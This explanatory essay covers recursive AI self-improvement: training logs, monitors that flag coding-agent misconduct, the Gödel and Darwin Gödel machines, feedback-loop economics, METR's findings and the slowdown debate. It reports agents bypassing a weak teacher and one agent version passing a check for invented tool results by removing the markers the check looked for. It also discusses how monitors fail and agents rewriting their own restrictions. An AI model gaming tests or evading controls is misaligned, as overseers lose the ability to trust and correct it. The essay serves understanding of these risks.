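Automated loops can leave much better records than human researchers do. Engineers can look up which problems a model practiced on, which commands an agent ran and how each change scored. Chen and colleagues note that people can inspect and edit an agent's scaffolding (the prompts, tools and code around the model). If an agent rewrites 40 lines of a training program, a programmer can read those lines, undo the change and repeat the test, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights this way.

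Records help most when people have a specific question. Anthropic's researchers caught their agents bypassing the weak teacher, and Pu and colleagues traced the collapse in Python to programs with unpredictable output. In both cases, the researchers could check a suspicion against a record of what had happened.

No one can read everything a model writes during training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to read them, and many take far longer than a minute. A random sample easily misses rare problems. If 1 answer in 10,000 is faulty, there are about 530 faulty answers in total, but someone who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

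Developers therefore use other models to do the first reading. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 tasks based on its employees' past work with coding agents and had a monitor classify the results. The monitor flagged 34 cases as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object to what Astra did. People can study 34 cases closely, but the monitor also attached a minor flag to 13.6% of the tasks, or about 7,400, which is a lot to read for one test of one model.

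People then depend on the monitor for everything they don't read. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, more than twice as many as Astra, and OpenAI treats the difference as evidence that Astra behaves better. Some of the difference could reflect cases the monitor missed, since Astra is harder to monitor. This is less of a concern for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognize them without the chain of thought.

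Even with a complete log, people may not be able to tell what a result means. Automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims, according to Chen and colleagues, "resist auditing". An auditor can confirm that an agent ran an experiment and still not know whether the experiment supports the conclusion. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a preference for cats by training on numbers generated by another model with that preference, and an auditor could check every number without finding anything about cats.

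Most people can't examine the logs because the companies keep them private. Even outside reviewers who see internal records may not be free to publish them, as METR's redacted report shows.

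## Could people be removed entirely?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

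Good's machine can, by definition, design a better one, but an explosion doesn't automatically follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that improvements may get harder to find or may depend on something the machine can't supply. If the first generation gains 10 points and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below 20 points, however many generations follow.

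### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. People give it a utility function, which defines success, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own code. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches systematically for proofs. If the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring higher expected utility than continuing to search, the program makes the change. A rewrite can alter any part of the program, including the proof search, so the machine could get better at improving itself.

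As long as the axioms are true, the proof requirement rules out changes that are harmful on average, but it also rules out nearly every useful change. For example, nobody can prove that a higher learning rate will help a language model write better code, because the result depends on data the model has not seen yet. Some good changes may have no proof even in principle, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

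In practice, tests replaced proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code and tries each new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later versions can branch off from any of them. In one test, the agent went from solving 20% of real software problems to solving 50%, although its language model never changed. But a test covers only the problems in it, and agents can exploit its flaws. One version got a perfect score on a check for invented tool results by removing the markers that the check looked for.

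People can stay out of the individual rounds of improvement while still designing the loop, and even if they hand over the design, they can still choose its purpose. Nobody took part in the rounds of AlphaGo Zero's training, and agents that edit training code have taken over some of the design. A Gödel machine could redesign its whole improvement procedure without a person approving the rewrites, but people would still write its utility function. As of October 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, no publicly known system set its own research agenda.

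### Rewards taken from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to remove people as graders. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that models trained on human text and human ratings can't get far beyond what people already know. A person rating an untried plan may reject a good one because it looks strange. Silver and Sutton propose agents that act over months or years and learn from what happens. The agents' rewards would come from measurements, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or carbon dioxide levels for a system that works on climate change.

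Such measurements are still proxies. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate could score well by recommending beta blockers to a healthy person. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that decides which measurements count toward the reward, based on what the user asks for and how satisfied the user is later. A little human feedback would then guide a lot of unsupervised practice, so people would still set the goal but would no longer grade each attempt. Silver and Sutton also accept some human reports as rewards from the world. For example, someone who says they liked a cake after eating it is reporting a consequence of baking it, which they could not do from reading the recipe alone.

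Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a startup he had founded two months earlier. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The funding reflects investors' confidence and is not evidence that learning from experience will work outside games.

### Automated researchers

The large AI laboratories rely more on the trend in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. Then they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", Claude would build and train its own successors. Anthropic gives no date for this stage and says it is not inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared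 for.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the company says that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices". Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of that year, and would do so no later than 2027.

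Forecasts differ widely, partly because they cover different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. They also cite a METR study from August 2025, in which experts and people with a strong forecasting record estimated the chance of a milder event, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. The study is older than most of the evidence on AI research agents, and Clark works for a company that is building them.

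### Choosing what to evaluate

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues makes the most developed case that people will be hard to remove. A self-improving loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment, and it can improve only as far as that signal is reliable. Reliable signals exist for code and proofs but not for research plans. In a test called SoundnessBench, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had already scored for soundness. The models were generally too optimistic.

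Better graders might solve that problem, but Chen and colleagues argue that deciding what is worth evaluating comes first. Suppose a system raises its accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 99.7% to 99.8%. The gain is real and measured correctly, but hardly anyone needs it. No score inside the loop can show this, because every score measures performance on a task that has already been chosen.

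The best evidence on this question comes from A-Evolve-Training, which completed its four rounds of training another model without human involvement. Partway through, candidates kept setting new records on its own development score without improving on an external target. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. The system finished 8th of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

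This shows that a loop can sometimes detect when its grader has stopped working. But this loop had an outside result to compare with, and people had set its objective. It corrected how it pursued that objective and never had to evaluate whether the objective was worthwhile.

Models also seem to be getting better at research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of people and models on AI research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. Deciding what to try next is still easier than choosing a field of work. A model might learn to choose projects too, if it could observe which ones proved worthwhile. But someone would have to define "worthwhile", and a model that did this alone would be applying preferences that its training happened to produce.

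### Chips and real-world tests

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He points out that computer systems have refined themselves through feedback for decades, but argues that to improve recursively, a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

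This objection is weakest on training, because agents already change training procedures and keep the changes that help. The need for real-world tests depends on the task. A system that proves theorems needs only a proof checker, but a robot has to be tested in real kitchens and a drug in real patients, which takes time however clever the designer is. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about their own proposal and regard the delay as a natural brake on self-improvement.

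Bentley's point about hardware is harder to answer. AlphaEvolve has simplified circuits in Google's AI chips, but people still build the factories, power stations and data centers, and they can refuse to build them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

The best reply is that better software might be enough on existing chips. Economists disagree about this, and results can differ even within a single study. According to Chen and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading laboratories for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labor can replace computing power. In their basic model it can, so software alone could accelerate progress. When they account for the growing size of leading experiments, it can't, and a shortage of chips would limit progress even with a very large number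 of AI researchers.

Bentley's argument is therefore strong against removing people from the industry that supports AI, but weaker against removing them from AI research.

### What counts as the "self"

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. He adds that recent progress has been greatest on tasks that software can check, and that this doesn't show progress in the other skills self-improvement requires.

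Some experiments suggest that self-improving models still need outside input. Anthropic's agents settled on similar ideas unless people gave each one a different starting direction, and R-Zero's question-writing model kept returning to old questions. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematical argument that a model trained on its own output deteriorates if the share of outside information falls towards zero.

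Outside information can come from sources other than people. AlphaZero played only against itself, and the rules provided a correct result for every game. A language model can get new information by running an experiment or working with a differently trained model. Salvaggio accepts that a system could produce variety automatically. Nobody knows how little outside information would be enough, and Chen and colleagues list this question first among the field's open problems.

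The meaning of a self-improvement claim also depends on what the "self" includes. Anthropic has been improving itself for years if its staff count as part of the self, but Claude's weights alone can't improve without training software, chips and graders. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people, because responsibility passes to AI gradually.

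### When a loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues put Good's assumption into a form that can be measured. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, a better AI system adds to research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better AI system. In simplified notation, the strength of this loop is

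$$G = u \times r \times k$$

Here $u$ is the increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research, $r$, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra effort. The last factor, $k$, converts better algorithms back into points on the index. Progress accelerates without outside help if $G$ is above 1, while each gain leads to a smaller one if $G$ is below 1.

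Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $k$ at 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if $u$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Suppose a new model is one point better and raises research effort by 9%. Algorithms then become 9% more efficient, which adds 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59 points. That gain leads to another gain of 0.34 points, and so on. The table compares this loop with two stronger ones.

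| Extra research effort per point | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 15.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 3.71 |

The 9% is the paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported being four times as productive with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true percentage may be further below the threshold. But they also think the percentage is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

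A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If software already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Some better algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so progress could stall without more chips. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks that are easy to check, with much slower progress elsewhere.

### Whether METR's findings change the verdict

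METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared seven weeks after the economics paper, whose lead author also works at METR. Its central finding is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which might seem to refute the estimate that the loop is still too weak.

A feedback loop with a strength below the threshold of 1 still amplifies progress that comes from new staff and new chips. At a strength of 0.5, each point gained from these sources grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 points in total. That would double the speed of progress, but the acceleration would end if staff and chips stopped growing. If AI causes only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, a strength of 0.4 is enough for the doubling.

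This arithmetic assumes that the loop has had time to take full effect. If the loop has become stronger only recently, the present speed understates its strength, and even a loop with a strength above 1 would pass through a doubling of speed as it accelerated. METR's estimate is consistent with both possibilities.

The staff polls point more towards a strong loop. If Anthropic's newest internal model scored less than about 5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, the doubling in self-reported productivity between the two would be more than 15% per point. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

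Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

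The September conclusion is therefore less secure, but the published findings don't overturn it. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much research effort a one-point improvement in a model adds, and METR's redacted report doesn't provide that evidence to outsiders.

### Keeping people in by choice

Even if people could be removed entirely, it might be better to keep them involved. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue for this in a 2025 paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Both have helped build systems that reduce the human role. Weston worked on Self-Rewarding Language Models and Foerster on The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They now propose training AI specifically to do research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that both people and AI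 become more capable. They expect this to be safer and faster than autonomous self-improvement.

Keeping people involved can be faster only while they contribute something that AI can't. At the stage Cotra calls supremacy, removing people would raise productivity, and a company that kept them would fall behind one that didn't. The safety argument for keeping people would still hold, but it would take a law or an agreement to make companies accept the lower productivity.

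Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that would work across a range of speeds of progress. They point out that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also see an existing security risk. A research agent inside a laboratory has an insider's access to code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of it could subtly influence later systems. Rachel Steratore, a co-author, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare (*What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, 2026).

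The design of the loop also matters for safety. Chen and colleagues describe research arguing that controls must sit outside the software an agent runs in, because an agent that can rewrite that software could rewrite its restrictions. By this argument, people could safely leave individual rounds to AI only if the agent had no access to the controls.

### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Some critics want more than a slowdown. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that fully autonomous AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

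One objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic accepts this, and offers to slow or pause only if its global competitors verifiably do the same. Delay would also postpone the benefits that the companies expect in science and medicine. People who think those benefits are large and the self-improvement loop is weak have good reason to see a slowdown as premature.

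One reason OpenAI gives for continuing is that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. But the company admits that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities. Automation could speed up capabilities more than safety because safety results are harder to grade. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but much harder to tell whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

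Anthropic's offer also depends on verification, for which there are few tools. Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company could stay below that limit and use its computing power to run AI systems that do research instead, which is harder to observe from outside. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed in the company would see more. But Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on how a laboratory could show that its training loop is not improving itself beyond an agreed limit.
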